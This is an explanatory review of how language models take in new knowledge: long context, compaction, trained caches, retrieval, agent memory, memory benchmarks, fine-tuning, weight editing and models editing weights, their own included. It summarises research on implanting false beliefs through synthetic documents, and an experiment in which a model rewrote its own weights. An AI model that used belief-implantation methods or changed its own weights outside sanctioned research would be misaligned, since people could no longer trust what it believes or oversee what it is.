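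The position of a fact in the text can matter too. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were least accurate when the evidence lay near the middle of the text, a weakness that researchers first described in much older models. Models can also make up more answers when the text is longer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models lost a median of 10.4 points when the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, though one model lost none. The drop was largely because most of them made up more answers about things that the documents did not contain.

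Training a model for long texts may itself make the model perform worse. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared long-window and short-window versions of two families of open models, and the long-window version did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons.

New designs may push the limit well past 16 million tokens. *MSA* (2026) describes a model that attends to only a selected part of its stored text. Its score for answering questions fell by just 8.8% between 16,000 and 100 million tokens, whereas the score of the ordinary model it was built on had already collapsed at 512,000 tokens. But the test mainly required finding the right passages. The assistant with the diary could probably find Petrie's name in a year of entries, but it is much less certain that it could draw on hundreds of past council decisions to judge a new planning objection.

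### Compaction

When the context window fills up, most products use compaction, in which the model summarizes the older text and the software replaces that text with the summary. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do this during long tasks. The summary may say that the assistant wrote to the mayor but leave out her name, because it is impossible to predict which details later questions will need.

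Zweiger and colleagues tested how much worse Qwen3-4B answers questions about research papers when it is given a summary instead of the full text. The model scored 0.44 with the full paper, 0.28 with a summary a tenth as long, and 0.10 with no text. On dense patient records, it did no better with a summary than with no text.

Their alternative shrinks the cache instead of the text. It keeps a small number of the original keys, then calculates values and adjustments so that attention gives nearly the same outputs as before on a sample of queries. At a tenth of the original size, this scored 0.43, almost as high as with the full paper. The method takes seconds or minutes and needs no gradient descent, but they tested it only on models with up to 12 billion weights. *Still* (2026) compresses the cache in one pass through a trained add-on, so that an agent can repeat the compression as it works.

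### Cartridges

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) went further and trained the cache itself. They started with the keys and values of a document's first few hundred or thousand tokens, then adjusted them by gradient descent until they could stand in for the whole document. The model's weights stayed frozen throughout. The finished cache, called a Cartridge, is a file that the software can load at the start of any chat.

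Their first attempt trained the Cartridge to predict the document's own text. It memorised the text almost perfectly in a 107th of the memory but could not support other kinds of question, much like the small models that could recite biographies without answering questions about them. So the researchers gave the model one chunk of the document at a time and had it write questions and answers about the chunk. They then trained the Cartridge by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the output probabilities of another. Here the "other" is the same model with the chunk in its context. Training looks for the Cartridge Z that minimises

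Σ D( p(next token | chunk, conversation so far) ‖ p(next token | conversation so far; Z) )

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first and is zero when they are equal.

Cartridges made this way matched the results of reading the full text while using 38.6 times less memory on average. The reduction ranged from about 10 times for patient records to about 100 times for research papers. At the average rate, the 5.2 terabytes for an employee's reading would shrink to about 136 gigabytes, though the longest text tested had only 484,000 tokens. That text was a textbook of Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, and it was nearly four times as long as the model's context window. The model translated Kalamang better with a Cartridge of the whole book than with the book's first 130,000 tokens in context.

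Gradient descent produces a Cartridge, which persists in a file as weights do, but the software loads it where a prompt's keys and values would go. With a Cartridge of the council's minutes, premise 1 of the sceptical argument stays true, yet the system has taken in new text by training. Keeping the weights frozen also protects what the model already knows. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared Cartridges with low-rank updates (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that learns a small added matrix instead of changing every weight freely. As the low-rank update grew, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 54.7 to 45.3, compared with a fall to only 54.3 for Cartridges of about the same size. The method may work for skills as well, since *ReasonCACHE* (2026) used a trained cache to improve the reasoning of a frozen model.

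Training a good Cartridge took about half an hour on eight H100s for a model of 8 billion weights. That is far too slow for learning from a remark in a chat, but the town hall could train one each night on that day's documents. The researchers found that a model could use two Cartridges together without further training, for instance to answer questions that needed the annual reports of both AMD and Pepsi. After six months, the town hall would have about 125 to load at once, but the researchers did not test more than two.

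## Search, notes and memory kept outside the model

In December 2026 the resident of Dunmarsh again asks a chatbot who the mayor is. This time the chatbot searches the web, finds a report of the October election and answers Joan Petrie. Without that report, its weights would still make Harold Pym the more likely answer. With web search or any other external memory, the answer therefore depends largely on whether a program finds the right text to put in the context window.

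### How retrieval finds a passage

Suppose Dunmarsh council wants an assistant that can answer questions from forty years of minutes, which would overflow even a million-token context window. The usual method is retrieval. Software cuts the minutes into passages of a few hundred words and builds an index of them. The simplest index lists which words occur in which passages, like the index of a book. A more flexible kind uses an embedding model, a small neural network that turns each passage into a vector. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. When a clerk asks a question, the software computes a vector q for the question and compares it with the vector d of each passage:

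similarity(q, d) = q·d / (|q| |d|)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and usually much lower when the texts are unrelated. A search for "Who is in charge of the town?" can find "Councillor Petrie received the mayoral chain", even though they share almost no words. The software puts the five or ten best matches into the context window along with the question.

Adding a fact this way takes seconds. The software indexes one more document, with no gradient descent and no risk to what the model has already learned. Correcting or deleting a fact is about as easy.

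But the model receives only the passages that rank near the top. If the clerk asks how often the council has refused barn conversions since 2010, ten passages will probably not cover every refusal. If she asks what the mayor does for a living, the passage she needs may be an old notice about Joan Petrie's veterinary practice, which ranks low because it never mentions a mayor. Assistants can solve this second problem by searching twice, so that the first search shows that Petrie is mayor and the second looks for Petrie. The archive's years of old articles about Mayor Pym also compete with newer ones for the top places. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "functional forgetting" for a record that still exists but has fallen too far down the ranking to reach the model.

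### Notes that a model writes for itself

Retrieval from the minutes supplies facts somebody has already written down. To get better at a job, an assistant also has to record what it learns as it works, so many systems have the model write its own notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes records of particular episodes, general facts, and procedures. After the council rejects one of its planning objections, the assistant could note the episode ("objection 114 failed"), a general fact ("this council ignores objections about house prices") or a procedure ("check the flood map first, then quote the local plan"). The general fact and the procedure could help with objections to future proposals, so good notes might pass on some of a skill.

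The assistant has to choose what to write before it knows what it will need, which is also the weakness of compaction. It can also draw the wrong lesson, for instance if the council ignored house prices only once, because the meeting was running late. A mistaken rule may do more harm than a mistaken entry in a long log, because it can mislead the model every time the software puts it in the context window.

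### Memory in ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes called "saved memories". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post about the feature, ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Once the trip was over, the note was out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a process it calls dreaming, which reviews a user's past chats in the background and decides what to keep. A stronger version, which OpenAI began releasing in 2026, also revises the notes as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

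Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores for ChatGPT's memory in 2025 and 2026. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, which means ChatGPT still failed about one recall test in six after the upgrade. Adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%.

As of late October 2026, ChatGPT could draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the feature does not keep every detail, and that ChatGPT looks for past information only when doing so is likely to improve a response. Saved memories are stored separately from chats, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. OpenAI may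 also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns that setting off. A saved memory could therefore have some influence on a later model's weights, though one user's saved memory is unlikely to teach that model a fact.

Claude has a memory of individual users, and in Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, it also has a memory shared by a whole team. AI Engineer's account of its 2026 conference gives an example in which users in a channel tell Claude Tag to investigate outages but not warnings, and the agent then applies this preference for everyone who uses it in that channel.

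A model may fail to look up information stored outside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a case where Claude risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution. The card lists this among the shortcomings of Mythos 5 compared with human researchers.

### Continual Learning Bench

OpenAI's scores measure whether ChatGPT recalls and respects what a user has said. To find out whether memory also improves a system's work, researchers have to give the system the same tasks with and without access to its past experience.

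*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tested twelve systems. (It is a different benchmark from the similarly named CL-bench.) It has six sequences of tasks, 301 tasks in all, and two or three specialists checked each sequence for realism. The tasks in each sequence share a hidden structure that a system can't know from its training but could discover as it works.

One sequence has 40 questions about a database of Amazon reviews. The researchers gave the columns obscure names and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. For each question, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers, and a correct answer scores the fraction of those queries left unused. An agent that remembers where the data is needs fewer queries. After question 20 the researchers changed the database, so some of what the agent had learned became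 wrong.

The measure of learning is the normalized gain:

gain = (reward with history − reward without history) / (maximum reward − reward without history)

In the database task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average reward of 0.16 when it started each question afresh and 0.38 when it could see its whole history. The maximum reward is 1, so the model gained 0.21 of a possible 0.84, or 25%, from seeing its history. Subtracting the reward without history separates what a system learned during the test from what it could already do. The table gives the same calculation for all six tasks, using the totals that Asawa and colleagues published.

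| Task | Length | What a system can learn | Gain of Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | Growth rates and the effect of prices | 71% |
| Querying a database | 40 questions | Where the data are and how they are coded | 25% |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, even when silent | 24% |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 bugs | How two projects organize and test their code | 23% |
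| Estimating survival from an invented disease | 20 data sets | Risk factors that recur under different names | 7% |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | 3% |

The average is 25.4%, the best of any system, but sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of it. The other five tasks average only about 16%.

Keeping the whole history is the simplest kind of memory, and the researchers compared it with several others. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, condense their history as it grows. In a notepad system, the model maintains structured notes, and the software includes them in its input at every step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook and updates it after each task.

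| What the system keeps | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Compacted history (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% | not tested |
| Mem0 | not tested | 20.2% | not tested |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| ACE | not tested | 8.6% | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for ACE, which gained less than half as much as plain history with the same model and cost over three times as much to run ($63 against $18). The conclusion is doubtful for Mem0, which had the same average gain and cost as plain history. Mem0 did better on the database and the bugs, perhaps because knowing a few facts about the layout helps a lot in those tasks. Plain history did much better on the radio signals, where the system had to combine evidence from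 many scans. The margins of error are also wide, at 9 points either way for GPT-5.4 with plain history.

### How memory goes wrong

In 16 of the 72 combinations of system and task, the system did worse with its history than without it, though some of these differences are small enough to be noise. The worst case was poker, where Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands when it started each hand fresh, but 115 when it kept a notepad.

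In the database task, the systems often reached a wrong conclusion early and kept using it, even when the feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The change after question 20 made this worse, because a note about the old database looks just as reliable as a note about the new one. Similarly, an assistant at the town hall might keep quoting a planning rule after the council repealed it.

A system can also give too much weight to the latest result. In the sales task, an agent that had scored 0.945 concluded that its forecasts for New York had been too high. It predicted that one bed frame would sell about 228 units a year for five years. When its score fell to 0.936, it concluded that its forecasts had been too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580. It changed direction after a single new score, even though it still had years of sales history to draw on.

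In the disease task, the agent had notes but did not apply them. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, and the fifteenth data set lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. Earlier data sets had contained some of these variables, such as family history and scores on cognitive tests. The agent concluded that the 28 groups belonged to another study and gave the same three numbers for all of them, which scored almost nothing.

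Notes did have the advantage of carrying over better when conditions changed. Asawa and colleagues measured how much of each gain came from the first task after a change, such as a new poker opponent, when a system has only its older knowledge to use. GPT-5.4 with its whole history gained almost nothing on these tasks. The Sonnet notepad carried over the most, although it was slower to adapt to new information afterwards.

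### Other tests of learning from experience

Asawa and colleagues designed their tasks so that earlier ones would help with later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared sequences of this kind with sequences in which earlier tasks were not guaranteed to help. Without that guarantee, memory often brought limited gains and sometimes made agents worse. A clerk with varied work might therefore get less from an assistant's memory than Continual Learning Bench suggests, though planning objections to the same council probably have a lot in common.

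Memory does better in *SCLATE* (2026), which compares ten combinations of agent software and memory across ten models. Over 346 rounds of tasks, every combination with memory beat the same software without it, for every model. But agent software often has its own memory, and adding a separate memory system to it lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. No single system was best for all models.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examines an agent that kept all its knowledge in a directory of files while it played through the levels of unfamiliar games. The agent carried the rules it had learned from one level to the next, but discarded the scripts it had used to find them. Outdated files sometimes made it do worse on a new level, and the researchers found a way to fix this.

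How much a model learns from experience also depends heavily on what the experience contains. In *AHABENCH*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had seven models attempt mathematical programming problems, then showed them either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code. All of this stayed in the context window while the models tried the same computation on new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the 50 new problems after the full explanation and 6% after the answer alone. The gap was at least 32 percentage points for every model. An assistant whose notes say only that objection 114 failed is in much the same position as a model that has seen only the answer.

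In another of their tests, a model can ask 20 questions to work out the hidden explanation of a strange story. Qwen averaged 24 points out of 100 when it had seen no other stories, and 37 after working through six others and reading their solutions. Of the five models tested, only Qwen clearly improved. Generous hints about the story itself helped Qwen much more, and with them it scored 86.

### Slay the Spire

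The models in Continual Learning Bench date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of the same kind of memory. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it reported an experiment with Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player fights through a series of acts. Persistent memory in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

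Anthropic's announcement gives only these ratios, not the scores, so a threefold improvement could mean 3 points instead of 1, or 30 instead of 10. Fable 5 is also the stronger model in general, which may be why it got further in the game. Still, the result fits with the differences between models on Continual Learning Bench, where Sonnet 4.6 gained four times as much from its whole history as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. How much a system learns from external memory depends partly on the model that reads it, so a better model can help even if the software stays the same.

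In an experiment with the sequel, Slay the Spire 2, structured memory did better than plain history. The Decoder reports that an agent with structured memory won 6 of 10 games, while two publicly available agents that kept a growing transcript won none of their 5 games each and used 66 to 90 times as many tokens per point scored. All three relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro for strategy, the only model in the table above that gained more from a notepad than from its whole history. The agents may also have differed in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole gap. The Decoder adds that memories seem to work poorly for any model except the one that wrote them. If this is generally true, an assistant could lose part of what it has learned each time its developer replaces the model, which now happens every few months.

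### Is external memory an adequate substitute?

Premise 2 of the sceptical argument looks wrong for facts. A chatbot with web search or a saved note can name the mayor of Dunmarsh in any new chat, use her name in a letter and stop using it once someone else is elected. It will make mistakes when the search fails or the note is out of date, but training the model on a few articles about her would probably not give better results.

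The 25.4% figure for skills may support premise 2 less than it seems to, because some of the maximum rewards are out of reach for any learner. A perfect score requires fixing every bug in a single step on the software task, and answering even the first question without looking at the data on the database task. There is also no human score for comparison yet. Human baselines for some of the tasks are still in progress, according to the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. A skilled analyst might capture 90% of the possible gain or only 40%, and the case for premise 2 would be much stronger at 90%.

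The length of real jobs is a better argument for the premise. The longest sequence in the benchmark has 120 short tasks, so most of a system's history can stay in the context window, and keeping all of it gave the best result. A real job might require reading perhaps 16 million tokens in six months, so a system would eventually have to summarize, select or search its history. On the benchmark tasks, the systems that did so mostly learned less.

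However, premise 2 compares external memory with changes to the weights, and Asawa and colleagues tested only external memory and context. They hope other researchers will add methods that update the weights. On 25 November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, though their scores had changed slightly. Claude Code now matched Sonnet 4.6 with plain history at 24.1%, and with GPT-5.4, Mem0 scored 22.4% against 18.9% for plain history. If a model that trained every night captured 60% of the possible gain on the same tasks, notes would look like a poor substitute for training. If it captured 20%, a town hall would have little reason to prefer it to an assistant that keeps notes.

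## Writing new facts into a trained model

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument claims that developers cannot reliably write new knowledge into a model's weights, and that they cannot do so without losing old knowledge. These claims need separate evidence, because a developer could add new facts and still lose old ones. For the resident of Dunmarsh, the first question is whether a developer can make a model name Joan Petrie when it has no search, no notes and nothing about her in the chat.

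### What one training step changes

The usual method is fine-tuning. Most of a model's weights are entries in matrices. A layer receives a vector x, multiplies it by a matrix W and passes on the result. Suppose the developer trains on the sentence "The mayor of Dunmarsh is Joan Petrie". At "is", the model gives "Joan" a low probability, so the loss is high. The training program works out a vector g, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each entry of the layer's output rose slightly. The gradient step for this matrix is

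W ← W − η g xᵀ

where g xᵀ is a table the size of W. Each of its entries is one entry of g times one entry of x. A table of this kind is called a rank-one matrix. For any other input x′, the step moves the layer's output by

−η (x·x′) g

The shift is large when x′ resembles x, and zero when the two are at right angles.

Suppose that x·x is 1. If the question "Who runs Dunmarsh town hall?" produces a vector x′ with x·x′ = 0.2, it gets a fifth of the push towards "Joan". If "The mayor of Saltby is" produces one with x·x′ = 0.7, it gets seven tenths of the push, although Saltby has a different mayor. A model can therefore complete the training sentence correctly, fail to answer a reworded question and make a new mistake about a neighbouring town. Real training adds up such tables over many tokens and matrices, and text about other mayors can undo some of the unwanted push.

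Pretraining uses the same arithmetic on different data. A famous mayor appears in thousands of contexts in the pretraining data, while a fine-tuning set may contain one sentence about Petrie.

### Fine-tuning services in 2024

Customers cannot train a closed model themselves, but OpenAI and Google have sold fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples and gets access to a private version of the model. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how well these services taught facts to five models of the GPT-4 era.

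For new facts, Wu and colleagues used questions about Associated Press articles from September 2024, after every model's cutoff, and descriptions of invented people, such as a farmer called Falekefud Rabajevu who weighs 126 pounds. For replacement facts, they used real changes to medical guidelines and made-up new names for functions in scikit-learn, a programming library. The models trained on each question and its answer up to 30 times for new facts and up to 20 times for replacements. They were then tested on the same questions and on others that depended on the same facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

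| Question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, as trained | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| News, moved to a future date | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Invented people, as trained | 100 | 99 | 91 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented people, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Medical guideline, as trained | 96 | 60 | 72 | 16 | 26 |
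| Medical guideline, applied to a patient | 54 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 22 |
| Renamed function, as trained | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Renamed function, used in code | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 37% on reworded questions about new facts and 19% on questions that applied a replacement. These averages use each model's best result at any length of training, so they slightly overstate accuracy.

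One example shows how shallow the learning could be. GPT-4o learned that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit. When the same words were put in a different order, the model answered 93. When the question kept its wording but asked about the same day in 2025, which was still in the future, the model answered 103 again, though it should have declined to answer. These errors would be expected if training had tied the answer more to the wording than to the event. The training questions also all had answers, so none of them rewarded the model for declining.

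The models had more trouble using a fact than repeating it. On yes-or-no questions such as whether someone weighs more than 150 pounds, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 38% to 45%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. No model became significantly better at comparing two people.

FineTuneBench is better evidence about the commercial services it tested than about fine-tuning itself. Wu and colleagues used the default settings, as most customers would, except for the number of passes through the data, and the companies disclosed little about their methods. Lampinen and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it learned enough from their invented articles to get some reversed facts right. The failure of Google's service therefore probably had little to do with the model. It is also unclear why GPT-4o mini did so much better than GPT-4o on reworded questions. Wu and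 colleagues suggest that small models memorize more easily, but both models had memorized the news perfectly.

### Unknown facts and false answers

Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model worse at answering questions about other facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023.

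Gekhman and colleagues first tested what the model already knew. They asked each question using ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples, and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples for every prompt. If all 170 answers were wrong, they counted the fact as unknown. By this standard, the model did not know 36% of the facts in the collection, which came from the database Wikidata. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, fine-tuned the model on each set, and tested the resulting models on questions about facts not in the training data.

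The model learned the known examples much faster. Its accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it answered most of the known examples correctly but only a few of the unknown ones. With further training it learned the unknown ones as well, and its test answers got worse. A simple formula fits the results closely:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

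Here K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the examples are unknown, the formula gives about 40.5% once the model has learned all the known ones and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned all of both.

The damage was greatest when the model did not already know any of the facts in the training examples. After 50 passes over these examples, it correctly answered 55.8% of test questions about the facts it had originally known best, compared with 95.6% when the researchers stopped training early. After 50 passes over well-known facts, it correctly answered 98.4%, so the length of training alone does not explain the loss.

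A common explanation is that training on an unknown fact rewards the model for giving a specific answer that nothing in its weights supports, and that the model then does the same with other questions. The new facts may also partly overwrite old ones. Either process would produce the wrong answers that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

They found that a developer can avoid most of the harm by stopping early or by removing the unknown facts from the data. Both remedies suit someone who fine-tunes a model to change its style, but not someone who wants the model to know about Joan Petrie, because both mean giving up on teaching it new facts.

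### Many documents about one fact

These experiments mostly gave the model one question or statement per fact, which is probably the wrong way to teach it. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models could use what they had memorized only if they were trained on reworded biographies. SEAL is an MIT method in which a model writes its own training notes. In a test of SEAL, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered about 33% of the questions on a set of passages before training and barely more after training on the passages themselves, according to The Brighter Side's *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*.

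A simplified calculation shows why variety should help. Write the vector for each wording as xᵢ = s + rᵢ, where s is what all the wordings share (roughly, Dunmarsh and its mayor) and rᵢ depends on the particular words. If the developer trains on one sentence 100 times, the total change to the matrix is in proportion to 100s + 100r, so the answer depends on the wording as much as on the town. With 100 different wordings, it is in proportion to 100s + r₁ + … + r₁₀₀. If the r's point in unrelated directions they largely cancel, and their sum is only about ten times as long as one of them. The link from the town to the name is as strong as before, but the link from the wording is a tenth as strong. (This treats g as constant, whereas in practice it shrinks as the model learns.)

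Most research on teaching facts through fine-tuning has used paraphrases and other small changes to a sentence. In 2024, Yang and colleagues instead generated synthetic documents and continued a model's pretraining on them. Slocum and colleagues also used whole documents when they trained Llama 3.3 70B on facts such as the wrong temperature for baking cakes. They start with several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, including background and likely consequences. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then suggests particular documents, which it writes and revises. Fine-tuning on paraphrases of the description generalized less well, and Slocum and colleagues identify the diversity of the documents as a key reason.

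They also mixed in one ordinary web page for every synthetic document and put a tag at the start of each synthetic one. Without these precautions, the model tended to mention the new fact in answers to unrelated questions. For example, a chatbot trained only on articles about Petrie might mention her when someone asked for a soup recipe.

Most of the implanted facts held up in debate, and also when the researchers told the model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from common sense. Its belief fell only slightly. Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal vectors with simple classifiers, and found that implanted facts often looked like facts from pretraining, unless they contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had trained on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when it had to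 criticize a text stating it, so the correct law was evidently still in the weights.

Petrie's election is an easier case because no earlier text contradicts it except by naming a previous mayor. Some of the implanted facts were similar, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, after the model's cutoff. But the results for these facts are hard to interpret because the false version was often what anyone would have guessed. The original model also refused to answer about half of the open questions on such events because they came after its cutoff, and after training it still refused 20% of the time. A developer who trains a model on Petrie's election may therefore also have to train it to stop replying that it cannot know about October 2026.

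The claim in premise 3 that developers cannot reliably write knowledge into the weights is too strong for a single plausible fact. But the method requires a lot of text. At 500 words each, even 10,000 documents about one mayor would total 5 million words, and Slocum and colleagues used four times as many documents for each fact. They also mostly implanted one fact at a time, so their experiments don't show how well a model would absorb a whole day's news in one night.

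### Editing a single matrix

Knowledge editing is meant to take less computation than further training, because it calculates the change to the weights directly. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced.

Meng and colleagues first looked for where a fact takes effect, using causal tracing. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", and the model no longer gives the right answer. The researcher then runs the noisy sentence again but restores one of the original internal vectors. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that vector carried information about the city. Meng and colleagues found the decisive steps in feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the tokens that name the subject. These layers sit between the attention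 layers and process the vector at each token separately. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the tracing does not single out one layer, because it restores ten together, and that the fact is spread over several of them.

ROME nevertheless changes only one. A feed-forward layer has two main matrices, and ROME treats the second as a store of keys and values. At "Dunmarsh", the first part of the layer produces a key k*, and the second matrix W turns the key into a value Wk*, which adds information about the town. The editor searches for a new value v* that makes the model continue with "Joan Petrie". This search uses gradient descent, but it adjusts only v* and leaves the weights alone. The editor then changes the matrix to

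W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ / (u·k*), where u = C⁻¹k*

Multiplying W′ by k* gives v*, so the old key now retrieves the new value. For any other key k, the output changes by (u·k)/(u·k*) times the change for k*. C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of ordinary text, and using its inverse keeps these changes small for the kinds of key that occur most often. Like the gradient step for a single token, this edit adds a rank-one table to a matrix, but ROME calculates the table in full and adds it once, to a single matrix.

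MEMIT, a successor by Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), spreads related changes over several layers. It wrote thousands of facts into models with 6 billion and 20 billion weights.

The formula also shows what an edit will miss. The key k* belongs to "Dunmarsh". If a user asks which town Joan Petrie runs, the question doesn't name the town, so the layer never produces k*. If a user mentions Harold Pym, the layer produces a key for Pym, and the value stored there may still describe him as the mayor. A person who heard the election result would easily infer both that Petrie runs Dunmarsh and that Pym is no longer its mayor.

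Early tests of editing checked only whether a change worked on the original prompt and its paraphrases and left unrelated answers unchanged. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes harder tests. RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, and MQuAKE test whether a change spreads to facts that depend on it. QAEdit showed that edits can work on the prompt they were designed for but do worse on natural questions, in free-form answers and after a series of other edits.

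A newer method called AlphaEdit did not solve the problem in experiments by Slocum and colleagues. They broke each long description into single-sentence claims and edited every claim into the model, so the edits covered many of the fact's consequences as well as the fact itself. The models often learned one aspect of the fact without the rest. With retrieval, replacing one document changes what the model reads whenever the search returns that document, although the model still has to work out the consequences.

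### GPT-6 Astra edits a smaller model

In November 2026, several groups reported that language models could edit the weights of neural networks themselves. Rikiya Takehi of MIT and colleagues published the first report, on GPT-6 Astra, in a 2 November blog post that the Hindustan Times covered. Astra read the weights of small neural networks as plain numbers and proposed changes to them.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarizes Astra's work on one network, Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Astra could run the model on batches of practice problems up to 50 times but could not use gradients. It found that the model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens, and traced this to one direction in the internal vectors. It then subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on MATH-500,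 a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%.

Before the edit, the model could already solve many of the problems, but its loops stopped it from reaching an answer. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that the original model scores 41.0% on MATH-500 when it answers without writing out its reasoning first, so the edit did not teach it any mathematics.

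Kundu gave the same model to Claude Opus 5.5, which used different edits to raise the model's score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. Claude made the model choose tokens more randomly and adjusted the probabilities of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. When Kundu repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, no edit helped. If the edits had added mathematical knowledge, they would probably have improved Gemma's score at least a little.

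Quite different edits can also repair the same fault. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), one agent repaired a small language model in three separate runs, using a different edit each time. Each edit changed at most 0.0084% of the weights. Random changes of the same size in the same places had almost no effect.

### A model edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B edit its own weights. The model could see its graded answers to practice problems, read its internal vectors and write code that changed the weights. It then compared the edited version with the original on the same problems and decided whether to keep the edit. The software blocked it from using gradients or optimizers.

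The table shows accuracy on 490 mathematics problems that the model had not seen, with eight answers to each. In eight sessions, the model submitted an edit three times and withdrew five times. Two of the three edits brought a significant improvement.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% |
| After the edit from session 2 | 61.3% |
| After the edit from session 8 | 63.8% |

Again, the model had failed to stop. In an earlier session, 80.5% of its practice answers reached the 4,096-token limit before finishing, but 96% of those it finished were right. On one of the later test problems, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times. The best edit added 0.5 to one kind of parameter in every linear-attention layer, and after the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens. Adding the same number in each of these layers is very unlikely to have taught the model new facts about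 the world.

The model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, which cut the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The model found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also capped those in 19 other matrices, and accuracy recovered to 33.0%. Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought it to 55.0%. The model never saw the original values and did not restore them, so most of the knowledge must have survived in the rest of the copy, even though the noise had made it unusable.

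Neither Astra's edit nor the 27-billion-parameter model's edits to itself added facts. The edits are impressive as diagnosis, and better answers to mathematics problems are useful, but none of these edits would help a model learn a new fact, such as who won an election.

### Direct edits that do add something

von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, tested factual changes. An editing model received a goal and had to achieve it by changing the weights of Gemma 3 4B without gradients. Three of the 30 tasks replaced an outdated fact, with nine test questions in all.

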